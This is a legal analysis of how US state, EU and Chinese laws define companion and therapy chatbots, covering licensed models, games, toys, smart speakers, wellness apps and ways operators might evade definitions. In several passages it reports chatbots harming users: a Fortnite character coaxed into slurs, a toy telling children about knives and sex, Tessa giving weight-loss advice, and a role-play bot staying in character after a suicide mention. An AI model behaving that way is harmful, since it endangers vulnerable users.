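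Adam's Law excludes employers from its definition of operator, and may also exclude the companies that sell to them. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the exclusion applies to any organisation that offers a chatbot only to workers for use on the job, whether or not it employs those workers. A software company that sells an assistant only to employers could therefore claim the exclusion. The same company would be an operator for any version it offers to the public, even if both versions use the same model.

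### Who the operator is when the model is licensed

A business that puts its own name on the chat window is the operator even if an AI developer trained the model. Whether the developer is also an operator is harder to decide because the statutes define the role differently.

| Statute | Who is an operator |
|---|---|
| SB 243 | A person who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in California |
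| Adam's Law | A person who makes a "companion chatbot" available to a user in California |
| Article 47 | Anyone who "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user |
| Article 48 | Anyone who "provides" a covered AI companion to a user |

In the simplest arrangement, the shop sends each customer's message to the developer's servers, receives a reply and displays it under the shop's name. The developer provides a model to the shop, which provides a chatbot to the customer. Under Article 47, a plaintiff could argue that the law also covers the developer, since a company whose servers generate every reply could be said to operate the companion for the user. New York's legislators left out "operates for" when they wrote Article 48 and removed AI developers from its list of responsible parties, so the argument is much weaker under that article.

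If the shop instead embeds the developer's branded assistant in its website, both companies make it available, so both are probably operators. In a third arrangement, a business writes a persona, such as a wine expert, and publishes it inside the developer's app. SB 243's word "platform" suggests that the developer is the operator, because its app lets users engage with the chatbot. Adam's Law omits that word, so the business that created the wine expert might be an operator as well.

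A shop that runs its chatbot on a licensed model is responsible for software that it can't inspect. In California it has to know what the model is capable of, though the developer is much better placed to find out. If Adam's Law covers the chatbot and the shop allows children to use it, the shop must assess the risks before it offers a "substantially modified" chatbot, which includes a new version that materially changes how the chatbot performs. If the developer replaces the model, the shop may be offering a modified chatbot before it has assessed the risks. A careful shop would ask for notice of updates, the right to stay on the old version for a while, and the results of the developer's child-safety tests.

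The shop might also want the developer to share the cost of a violation, but the developer's standard terms may put all of it on the shop. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text that became Article 48, voids any contract term that shifts liability to a person "in exchange for their use or access" of an operator's products or services. Legislators probably had consumers' terms of use in mind, but the clause protects "any person". A developer that runs a public assistant is an operator, so the shop could argue that the clause also voids the liability terms in its licence for the developer's model. If the argument fails, the shop could owe penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for replies that another company's model generated.

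## Games, toys and voice devices

A game studio that licenses a language model for its characters, like a shop that licenses a support bot, answers for replies that another company's model generates, but the studio's characters are supposed to have feelings. Several states exclude game characters and smart speakers from their definitions, and the exclusions suit products with a narrow range of replies. In its 2026 law, the Washington State Legislature found that companion chatbots, "unlike social media platforms or video games", are uniquely able to imitate affection, but a game character that runs on a language model can do the same.

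### California's conditions for a game character

SB 243 excludes a bot only if it meets three conditions, the first being that it is "a feature of a video game". The law defines a video game as a game played on an electronic device that has its own monitor or connects to a screen, but it doesn't define "game". In *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, the lawyers Irvin, Bhargava and Knox (2026) suggest that a regulator might deny that a character is a "feature" of the game if it runs on an outside company's model. That reading seems weak, because the law doesn't mention who built the model, and studios have long licensed parts of their games from other companies.

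The second condition limits the bot to replies related to the game. A character that helps with homework does not meet it. A monk in a game about the Reformation can presumably discuss faith at length, because the game is about faith. A broader theme therefore lets a character discuss more topics.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that the bot "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game. The bot must be unable to discuss those three topics even when the game is about them. Irvin and colleagues mention *OMORI*, a game that portrays anxiety, trauma and suicide. A generative character that discussed the plot of such a game would not qualify for the exclusion. The statute doesn't define mental health, so it is unclear whether a widow's grief counts. Sexually explicit conduct has a narrower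 meaning, taken from federal criminal law, that doesn't cover a kiss or a declaration of love.

A game character that loses the exclusion is not automatically a companion chatbot, because it must also be capable of meeting a user's social needs. For example, a general designed only to give orders loses the exclusion if players can trick him into discussing depression, but he is still poorly suited to meeting their social needs.

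### What "cannot" requires a developer to build

A general language model has learned about depression and sex from its training text before a studio gives it a character to play. Telling it to stay in character makes off-topic replies less likely but doesn't remove its ability to give them. Bass, Berry & Sims reads the condition as being about what the character is capable of discussing. On a literal reading, tricking the character into an off-topic reply even once proves that it is capable of one.

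Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into *Fortnite* in May 2025, using Google's Gemini model and synthetic speech from ElevenLabs. Irvin and colleagues report that players almost immediately got the character to swear and use slurs. The same methods could draw a character into discussing self-harm.

A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion would need several layers of control:

- a filter that checks what the player says before the model receives it;
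- a second filter that checks each reply before the player hears it;
- a memory that stores events in the game and discards personal remarks;
- a switch that turns the character off.

Irvin and colleagues also advise adversarial testing before launch and keeping the character off messaging apps and social media, where it would look more like a companion.

Testing can show that failures are rare, but not that they are impossible. If testers try 30,000 times to draw the character into a barred topic and never succeed, the studio can be about 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 would work. If players make 200,000 such attempts a month, as many as 20 could still succeed. A court might read "cannot" as covering only ordinary play, but the statute doesn't include that limit.

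In the safer design, software interprets what the player says but chooses its answer from lines that people have written. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll from 2015, worked roughly this way. A character built like that can't discuss self-harm unless a writer gave it a line on the subject. The studio loses the improvised conversation that made a language model attractive.

If a player says he wants to die, the game has the same problem as the shop's bot did with a suicidal customer, because giving him a hotline number arguably counts as discussing self-harm. The game can avoid this by pausing the character and showing crisis information on a separate screen. SB 243 doesn't require this for an excluded character, so a studio that meets all three conditions may lawfully have no crisis protocol.

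### A shopkeeper, a lover and an app that calls itself a game

A scripted shopkeeper in a game offers the player a menu of questions and gives a written answer to each. It has no natural language interface in any useful sense and doesn't adapt its replies, so it doesn't meet the core test. Giving it emotional lines, such as grief for a dead brother, would not bring the studio under the law.

The talking ally among the five sample products is harder to classify. Suppose she runs on a general model, remembers what the player tells her and can fall in love with him. She can sustain a relationship, and a lasting romance is close to what the committee staff meant by social needs. Romance alone doesn't disqualify her from the exclusion. But players will tell a lover about their bad weeks, so to keep the exclusion the studio would have to make her unable to discuss depression. If it doesn't, she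 is probably a companion chatbot.

Adam's Law would then apply from July 2027, so for children the studio would have to work against the romance and turn off the ally's memory by default. The text on GovBuddy defines memory as the use of "prior conversations", so the ally could still know that the player spared a dragon, if the game records it as an event, but not that he told her about his father.

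The third case is an app where users invent characters and talk to them about anything. The operator awards points for each conversation and calls the app a game. It can argue that every reply relates to the game because the game consists of talking, so the second condition excludes nothing. The app still fails the third condition if its characters will discuss mental health or sex.

An operator could block those subjects and keep the rest. A virtual boyfriend that asks about the user's day, awards ten points for an answer and changes the subject when the user is sad might then fall outside both California laws. A regulator would have to persuade a court that awarding points doesn't turn a conversation into a video game. The legislature could settle this by requiring the game to have an object or activity apart from the conversation.

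### New York and interactive fiction

New York's Article 48 has no exemption for games. The first feature it restricts is any output suggesting that the system is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or has human emotions. Because this includes fictional characters, a game company can't defend such output by arguing that every player knows it is a story. A generative elf who says she is afraid breaks the rule, but a scripted elf with the same line doesn't, because the article covers only generative systems.

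A text adventure may fall outside this restriction if the system acts as a narrator. "The captain lowers her sword and begins to cry" describes a character without suggesting that the system is the captain. If the player addresses the captain and the system answers as her, the output does suggest that the system is the captain. Interactive fiction for minors might therefore be allowed if it is written in the third person, subject to the article's other restrictions.

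An age rating on the box or a button labeled "I am over 18" doesn't satisfy Article 48, so a studio has to check players' ages by a permitted method or give scripted characters to everyone it hasn't checked. Compliance is harder in shared worlds. Irvin and colleagues give the example of an AI bartender in a virtual tavern that responds to whatever players say. If one player in the tavern hasn't passed an age check, the studio may have to remove the bartender's personality for everyone there.

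This is a heavy restriction on fiction, but a chatbot playing a fictional character can still cause harm. Sewell Setzer confided in a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on toys, reproduces messages in which the bot stayed in character after he mentioned suicide. A better rule might let a chatbot play a character but require it to stop when a player is in danger.

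Article 48 is open to challenge here. In *Brown*, the 2011 case on violent games, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games as it does books and films. A studio could argue that its elf is fiction like any other, and the state would answer that nobody at the studio wrote the elf's lines.

### Game exclusions in other states

According to MultiState, most of the enacted state laws exempt AI features in video games, but the conditions for the exemption differ. Irvin and colleagues name New York and Nebraska as states without one. The table shows how some of the other states' exemptions apply to a generative character in a game about depression.

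| State | Condition on the character | Does the character keep the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| California | "Cannot" discuss the listed topics | No |
| Washington and Connecticut | The same, but the exclusion extends to a "gaming system or application" | No |
| Oregon | "Does not respond to input" on the listed topics | Only if it ignores what players say about them |
| Colorado, as the House passed its bill | Keeps its dialogue focused on the game | Yes |

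The reference to gaming systems probably helps a console maker whose assistant explains settings and suggests games. The first draft of the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* had a simpler exclusion for "in-game bots limited to gameplay functions", but legislators later replaced it with California's conditions.

The exclusion in *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) depends on what the software does, so a studio can answer a claim with transcripts. The wording also concerns only the player's input, so a character could apparently describe his own despair unprompted but couldn't reply when a player described hers. Taken literally, even "I can't talk about that" is a response. Oregon's core test protects studios more than the exclusion does, because the test covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship through three behaviours, as New York's 2025 law does.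 Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes this test as narrower than those in California and Washington.

The version that the Colorado House passed suits serious fiction best because it has no list of forbidden subjects. It also excludes characters in theme parks.

Losing the exclusion matters most in Washington and Connecticut, which have nearly the same definition. Neither state requires that a chatbot meet social needs, so a loyal companion in a long role-playing game easily fits the definition. Connecticut is setting up a pilot scheme in which independent bodies verify AI models. Irvin and colleagues recommend it to studios, but it would help little with the companion rules. Only the attorney general can enforce those rules, and a studio can't use its verification as evidence in the attorney general's cases, though it could when an injured player sues.

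### Smart speakers and voice assistants

SB 243 excludes a stand-alone device that works as a speaker, takes voice commands and acts as a virtual assistant, but only if it does not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or generate outputs" likely to stir the user's emotions. Bass, Berry & Sims tells clients that such devices aren't covered, without mentioning that condition.

A speaker that sets timers and reads the weather easily qualifies for California's exclusion for voice devices, but one with a generative model that remembers last week's conversations probably doesn't. If a man tells it that his dog has died, almost any decent reply will affect him emotionally. The exclusion therefore mainly covers devices that would hardly have met the core test anyway. California very probably treats a speaker that runs a general assistant with a memory like the same assistant on a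 phone.

Washington copied California's condition, but Oregon left it out. Oregon excludes a stand-alone device that is a speaker with voice commands "or acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant", even if its responses are affectionate. The friend app's operator could put its character into a bedside speaker without changing the software and argue that Oregon's law no longer applied.

The House version of Colorado's bill excluded an assistant for a consumer device if the assistant couldn't produce certain sexual material or "maintain" dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) replaced "maintain" with "encourage". The change is useful because an assistant that talks a frightened user through calling a hotline would still be excluded. California's game exclusion would benefit from the same change.

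In New York, neither the 2025 law nor Article 48 excludes smart speakers, and Article 48 expressly includes systems that people use by sound. A parent who set up a kitchen speaker may have proved her age, but her nine-year-old can talk to it too. The operator would have to tell their voices apart or remove the twelve features for the whole household.

Wearable devices fit these exclusions badly. Steinberg (2025), in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach*, gives the example of Bee, a bracelet that listens to everything its wearer says. California's exclusion does not cover a device that listens but has no speaker, so only the core test could keep such a device out of the law.

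### Talking toys

American product safety rules were not written for toys that act as a child's friend. Steinberg notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with physical hazards such as sharp edges, and that the federal children's privacy law covers a child's data but not what a toy tells the child. State definitions of companion chatbots fill part of this gap. Washington's and Connecticut's are broad enough to cover a teddy bear that uses generative AI and can simulate an ongoing friendship. New York's Article 48 prohibits such a bear from telling a child that it loves her. In Oregon, the maker could argue that the bear is excluded as a speaker with voice commands.

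California has gone further with Senate Bill 867, which, until 1 January 2031, forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot. Newsom signed it on the same day as Adam's Law. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes tests by the consumer group PIRG that were part of the reason legislators acted. PIRG examined four talking toys, three of them based on versions of ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, told researchers where to find knives and pills and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual practices and brought up new ones itself.

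The ban uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, including its exclusions. Under SB 243, the definition decides whether an operator needs a protocol and some notices, but under the ban it decides whether a company may sell the product. A toy maker therefore has a strong reason to argue that its toy doesn't meet "social needs", or to remove the toy's memory and argue that it can't sustain a relationship. The second argument fails if the features listed in the definition are only examples, which is the better reading.

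*SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a toy as a physical product that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with. A virtual pet on a tablet is outside the bill's ban because it isn't physical. A plush robot sold to lonely adults is also outside it, even if a grandchild plays with the robot. A "16+" label doesn't exempt a product plainly designed for small children.

An earlier version of the bill set the age at 18. The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, complained that it might cover products that nobody regards as toys. The lower age and the word "physical" partly address that complaint. Retailers also asked that sellers be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law. The enacted text has no such limit, so a shop that stocks a banned toy is in breach even if the packaging never mentioned a chatbot. Only people injured by a violation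 can sue.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban applies regardless of a toy's safeguards. That is true, and it is a defensible choice for a four-year pause on products for small children, but it gives makers no reward for building a safer toy.

Hello Barbie answered with lines that people had written, and it could bring up details from conversations weeks earlier. New York's Article 48 wouldn't cover the doll because it wasn't generative. California's definition doesn't require a generative model, and it arguably covers a doll that listens, picks a fitting reply and remembers what a child has told it. If so, a shop could sell Hello Barbie in New York but not in California, even though the doll could never have given Kumma's answers.

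## Therapy and wellness apps

The sample wellness app tracks moods, suggests stress-relief exercises and has a calm coach that asks every morning how the user slept and felt. Its operator has to check two sets of statutes, because several states also regulate therapy by AI. These therapy laws mostly extend the licensing rules for psychologists and counsellors, so they depend on whether someone is receiving treatment, whereas companion laws depend on whether a product invites a bond, though good therapy usually involves both.

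Tobey and colleagues count at least eight therapy laws, in Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) arrives at seven. It adds Colorado and omits Delaware and Utah, whose law permits therapy chatbots. Three of the eleven approaches that Gluck and Fryc identified concern therapy:

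- Bills on the Illinois model cover any AI used to provide therapy that requires a licence, without defining a chatbot at all.
- Bills in Alabama and Oklahoma cover a system that someone has intentionally designed or modified to give counselling or therapeutic support.
- Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana cover a system that talks like a therapist and also leads users reasonably to believe that it is treating them.

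### Illinois and the word "improve"

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025 as House Bill 1806, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" extends beyond clinical care, since even a yoga class can do that. Wellness apps offer exercises meant to improve mental health, so on a literal reading their operators are offering unlicensed therapy and could owe up to $10,000 per violation.

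The operator's best defence is an exception for self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A recorded breathing exercise fits easily. A chatbot that responds to a user's account of her divorce is a doubtful fit, because "material" suggests something every reader receives in the same form. The operator would answer that an interactive workbook also counts as self-help material.

The act also defines "therapeutic communication", which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. The friend app often does this, but the term applies only in clinical or professional settings and is mainly used to limit what licensed professionals may delegate to AI. These professionals also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Unlike the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, this rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers software that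 reads a client's typed messages.

### Nevada and Tennessee: what the maker built and claimed

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans AI systems that are "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. The word "specifically" protects general assistants, which can imitate a therapist because their training text described therapy. If a start-up instructs a model it has licensed to use cognitive behavioural therapy with anxious users, those instructions are strong evidence that its product falls under the ban.

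A separate Nevada rule bars AI providers from stating or implying that their system can give professional care, or from calling an avatar a therapist, counsellor or doctor. The list of barred titles doesn't include "coach", but it ends with any other term commonly used for someone who provides such care. Each violation can cost $15,000. Nevada defines professional care in terms of mental illness and emotional or behavioural disorders, so a coaching chatbot that deals only with everyday stress probably falls outside the definition.

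Nevada also has a self-help clause, but it protects only advertisements and statements about self-help products. An operator that honestly markets its app as self-help could still break the ban on programming if it gives the app hidden instructions to treat depression.

A Tennessee law forbids developers and deployers to advertise that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional", and people can sue over violations, according to LexBlog (2026). The law does not stop a company from selling a chatbot that conducts something very like therapy, provided the company doesn't present it as a professional. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is narrower. It bars nonhuman entities from holding medical and nursing licences and from using titles such as "doctor" and "nurse". A chatbot called "Dr. Calm" would be unlawful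 there, but the act doesn't mention therapists.

Some companion laws contain similar rules. Nebraska's law, for example, bars conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

### Utah: conversation and belief together

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot by two conditions. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist, and either its supplier represents or a reasonable person would believe that it can provide therapy or "help a user manage or treat mental health conditions".

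The second condition makes a disclaimer much less useful than it is in Tennessee. A woman who clicks past "this is not therapy" and then spends a month discussing her panic attacks with a calm, attentive chatbot could reasonably believe that it was helping her manage a condition, even if she knew it wasn't a therapist. It is less clear whether the definition covers an app for ordinary stress, because the chapter doesn't define "mental health conditions".

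Utah excludes technology that "only" provides scripted output, such as guided meditations, or that only connects users with a human therapist. A meditation app can therefore lose this exclusion by adding one generative feature.

The resulting duties are fairly light. Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user's first session, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. They may not sell users' messages or health information, and they must label advertisements. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation. A wellness company that the definition covers by accident can therefore comply and keep offering its product, whereas in Illinois it might have to withdraw it. The chapter does not require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, though all twelve companion laws do.

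### Four versions of the wellness app

Small changes to the app move it between the two families of law. The companion laws in the table are New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243.

| Version | Therapy laws | Companion laws | Wording that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded exercises and one fixed mood question a day | Outside | Outside | "Scripted output" in Utah; "self-help materials" in Illinois; no ongoing dialogue for New York |
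| "AI therapist" that forgets the user after each session | Covered | Outside in New York; arguable in California | The claim to treat; New York's requirement of memory |
| Generative stress coach with memory and a morning question | Outside in Nevada and Tennessee; arguable in Illinois and Utah | Probably covered in New York; arguable in California | "Improve" in Illinois; New York's "emotion-based questions" |
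| "AI therapist" with memory and a morning question | Covered | Probably covered in both | The claim to treat, together with New York's three behaviours |

The operator of the sample app markets it as a stress coach. The app has features that count toward New York's definition, since it remembers moods, asks about feelings without a prompt and keeps up a conversation about the user's life. The operator can still argue that it designed a coaching tool and not a "human-like relationship". In California, as with the tutor, coverage depends on whether the coach will talk about anything besides its exercises.

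### When disclaiming therapy makes a product look like a friend

Suppose the operator of the fourth version stops using the word "therapist", advertises "someone who listens" instead, and adds a notice that the app doesn't provide treatment. These changes remove the Tennessee problem and part of the Nevada one. In New York, the app still shows all three behaviours, and the attorney general can use the new slogan as evidence that the operator designed the app to simulate a relationship.

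The operator could instead emphasize treatment plans, symptom scores and clinical methods, but that would make the product harder to call a friend and easier to call unlicensed therapy. Changing the description can't take this product out of both families of laws. The operator would have to change the product itself, most simply by removing its memory or its questions about feelings, which are both useful to someone tracking her mood.

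The original GUARD Act ruled out this choice because it treated "therapeutic communication" as a companion purpose. Rhode Island has blurred the line between companion and therapy tools in a different way. It has enacted both a companion law and the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), but in an announcement the Rhode Island General Assembly used the companion law's title, "AI companion models", for tools that assist in therapy. Operators there also face uncertainty about when the therapy act takes effect. Becker's Behavioral Health reports 1 January 2027, while Orrick's *Rhode Island*, a law firm's tracker, lists 22 June 2026.

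### A hospital's chatbot for a teenager in New York

Neither of New York's two articles excludes health care. Article 47, the 2025 law, places little burden on a clinic because its requirements, a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the chatbot is AI, suit a therapy tool well. Article 48 is a much bigger obstacle to treating minors.

Suppose a private hospital wants to give a 16-year-old with panic attacks a chatbot to use between appointments. The New York State Senate's text restricts implying a professional relationship, asking unprompted emotional questions and using memory, so the chatbot can't ask unprompted how she has been feeling or recall which exercise helped last week. The exemption for a business's internal purposes doesn't apply, because she is a patient and not a member of staff.

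The hospital could keep part of the tool. A message such as "your therapist suggested this exercise" describes the therapist's relationship with the girl, not the chatbot's. The memory rule covers only information "acquired from the user", so the hospital could argue that it doesn't cover a treatment plan written by her therapist. The state might reply that the therapist learned most of the plan's contents from the girl. The ban on unprompted emotional questions is harder to work around, although the hospital could have a person send the morning question.

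### Exceptions for tested or supervised tools

Therapy laws differ widely in what they allow once a company has evidence or a clinician behind its product.

| State | Company offers the chatbot directly to the public | Licensed professional uses it with a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Banned, however well tested | May not conduct therapeutic communication; support tasks only |
| Nevada | Banned if specifically programmed to give care | Administrative tasks only |
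| Maine | Only in approved research or, according to Orrick, with federal health authorisation | Administrative and supplementary support |
| Vermont | Only in approved research | Allowed if the professional reviews and approves the services |
| Utah | Allowed, with the duties on disclosure, data and advertising | The chatbot chapter sets no separate rule |

The Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) lists an exception for research. Orrick's *Maine* lists another, for tools authorised by the federal health department or its Medicare and Medicaid agency. The Legislature's summary doesn't mention this second exception, so a company should check the statute before relying on it.

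The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) has the most developed clinical exception. A professional may use software authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration if the professional prescribes or recommends it. For other tools, the professional must review and approve any mental health services. This is manageable for a weekly treatment plan but hardly possible for a chatbot that replies to patients at any hour.

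One of the bill's supporters told VTDigger (*What's AI's place in mental health care*, 2026) that the main aim was "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots". The bill's definition may not achieve that. It covers services provided through therapeutic communications "and" therapeutic decisions, and it defines a therapeutic decision as the final clinical determination on diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot falls outside the definition because it consoles people and teaches techniques but never makes such a determination. Vermont's attorney general would reply that a chatbot that picks an exercise for an anxious user has selected a treatment. The act's stated purpose of protecting people from psychological harm and suicide supports the attorney general's reading.

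Utah, by contrast, gives suppliers a defence to certain claims under its professional licensing law if they have adopted and followed a qualifying policy and kept documentation, according to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*. This gives companies a reason to test their products, whereas in Illinois even excellent test results would not make a product lawful.

Connecticut's companion law has a rule on foreseeable harms to minors that allows mental health services only within what Tobey and colleagues call "tightly defined exceptions". A disclaimer gives an operator little protection under that rule. A stress-coaching chatbot that might end up counselling a 15-year-old needs either to fit an exception or to have safeguards that make this unlikely.

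### Medical-device rules follow the maker's claims

Exceptions for authorised products depend on the definition of a medical device. US federal law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent mainly from labels, advertising and other statements, though it can also consider how a company sells the product. Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. An app "for relaxation and stress" is therefore normally a wellness product, but the same software becomes a device if its maker advertises it for an anxiety disorder.

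The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines intended purpose by the maker's label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation, and its preamble states that software intended for lifestyle and well-being is not a device. If the sample wellness app reads only text, it would need neither medical approval nor registration as an emotion recognition system in the EU.

The FDA's rules fit poorly with state therapy laws. A wellness app that claims only to reduce stress avoids the FDA's rules, but it may still count as therapy in Illinois, where the definition includes services that "improve" mental health. The app also cannot use Vermont's exception for authorised devices unless the company claims a medical purpose and proves that the product works. When an FDA advisory committee discussed such products in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any mental health device based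 on generative AI.

### What the trials can justify

The Reason Foundation objects in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state may be denying residents a safe and effective new treatment. The best evidence for that view is a trial, also cited in Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, of Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The researchers reported in 2025 on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, 106 of whom received Therabot for four weeks while the other 104 were on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by fewer than 3 on the waiting list.

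That is a substantial difference, but people on a waiting list receive no attention, so the trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something to talk to. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 people, an app with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions every four weeks. The trial therefore supports an exception for supervised tools much better than one for apps that companies sell directly to the public.

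The Therabot study included only adults, so it offers no direct evidence for relaxing rules on minors such as New York's. It also gives a reason to keep therapy tools under some companion duties. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists, and Nicholas Jacobson, who led the research, said people almost treated the software like a friend. A therapy chatbot may therefore work partly because it is a companion, which is a good reason to let it remember patients but not to exempt it from having a suicide protocol.

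Trial evidence can quickly go out of date when a chatbot changes, as happened earlier with Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. In a randomised trial with about 700 women at high risk, Tessa answered from scripts and reduced concerns about weight and shape compared with a waiting list. The company that ran it later added generative AI, and in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline after it gave users advice on losing weight. An exception for "clinically tested" chatbots would have covered Tessa when it gave that advice, unless the exception applied only to the tested version.

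## How definitions invite evasion, and drafting that resists it

An operator can avoid a therapy law by no longer calling its wellness app a therapist, without changing the software, and companion laws allow similar moves. Evasion here means a change that takes a product out of a definition but leaves the harm in place. It excludes products that a law never covered, such as the general assistants that have so far fallen outside the UK's Online Safety Act, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

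### The cheapest way out of each definition

| Kind of definition | Example | Cheapest way out | What users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent test | GUARD Act as introduced | Rewrite the advertising and product plans | A new slogan |
| Behaviour test | New York, Article 47 (2025) | Stop asking unprompted questions about feelings | A friend who waits to be told |
| Capability test | California, SB 243 | Delete memory after each session and deny that the bot can meet social needs | Having to explain themselves again every evening |
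| Relationship test | China, Article 14 | Call the "big sister" a "best friend" | A new label |
| Biometric test | EU AI Act, emotion recognition | Infer mood from a transcript instead of the voice | Probably nothing |

An intent test based on marketing is the easiest to escape. Utah's House Bill 438 would have covered chatbots that simulate relationships or express feelings and are "primarily marketed for companionship", according to BillTrack50. The bill died on 6 March 2026. The friend app's operator could have quickly escaped that definition by rewriting its app-store listing. An intent test based on design, like the original GUARD Act's, is harder to escape because old product plans remain as evidence.

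A developer might avoid the definition in New York's 2025 law by instructing the model not to ask about feelings unless the user raises them. The app could still tell the user every night that it missed her.

A capability test is the hardest kind of definition to escape. An operator could forbid companionship in its terms of use, but the software could still provide it. OpenAI's ban on users under 13 didn't stop toy makers from putting its models into toys for small children. Removing the chatbot's memory is more likely to work, since Perkins Coie reads California's law as excluding bots that don't sustain a relationship across interactions. But this fails if the features listed in the definition are only examples, and it removes much of what a friend app's subscribers pay for.

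In the EU, an operator that switches from voice analysis to transcripts has arguably done what the rule intends, even if the user is just as attached to the app.

New York's Article 48, the 2026 feature restriction, is harder to evade because a product can't avoid it by looking less like a companion. Moving the company abroad doesn't avoid it either, because the New York State Senate's text treats conduct as wholly outside the state only if the user is physically elsewhere. Creativity Machine's *Regulating AI "Companion Chatbots"* explains that California's SB 243 likewise applies to any company in the world whose companion chatbot Californians can use.

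### Routes that work under almost any definition

An operator can claim that its product serves an excluded purpose. Crowell advised companies in 2025 to consider "clearly documenting its primary purpose as customer service or technical support". That is sound advice for a shop, but a friend app's operator could document the same purpose. Such a document would carry little weight in California, where the exclusion depends on how the bot is used, and more under New York's 2025 law, where one exclusion depends on what a company designed and marketed the product to do. Article 48's exclusion for a business's internal use doesn't require the bot to stay on topic, so an operator might offer "business accounts" to anyone who ticks a box claiming to be self-employed.

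Operators can also try to evade a definition by letting users create the companion. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companions that users configure themselves, observes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, so a companion differs only in its relational purpose and the settings that serve it. If the user chooses those settings, the operator can say it supplied a blank assistant. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI quotes a 2023 interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer said the fun was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want".

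The news site 404 Media reports that Pennsylvania has also sued the company, after characters on its platform claimed to be licensed medical professionals. Both the company and its users create characters, so the case may help settle whether an operator is responsible for a claim that a user wrote into a character. Drafters can settle that question in advance by treating any character that the operator hosts, recommends or lets users share as part of the operator's product.

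A company can also split the product from the operator. Gunderson Dettmer's law firm commentary *California SB 243* points out that the company offering the chatbot can't delegate its duties, so buying the model from another company doesn't help. Putting the app into a subsidiary with no money might help, since the law would cover the subsidiary but nobody could collect much from it. Kentucky's complaint mentions that Character.AI might license its technology for other companies to sell under their own names. One product could then have dozens of small operators, some of which might fall below a law's size threshold.

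### The one-million-user threshold

SB 243 has no size threshold, but Utah's House Bill 286 (HB 286) and Nebraska's Legislative Bill 1083 (LB 1083), both from early 2026, would have required child-safety plans only for chatbots with at least one million monthly users.

Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) applied the threshold to each "service". It also exempted providers with less than $25 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates' revenue with their own. Suppose the friend app has 2.7 million monthly users, who bring in an average of $12 a year each, or $32.4 million in total. The law covers it. The company then relaunches the app as three apps, each with its own character and 900,000 users:

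- Revenue is still $32.4 million, because the bill adds affiliates together.
- No single app has a million users, and the bill doesn't add users together.
- The company therefore has no covered chatbot and owes no plan.

The split works less well if people use more than one of the apps. If a fifth of the 2.7 million used two, the apps' active user counts would total 3.24 million, an average of 1.08 million each. The company would then need a fourth app, which would bring the average down to 810,000. A drafter could prevent this evasion by counting users across every chatbot that a provider and its affiliates offer.

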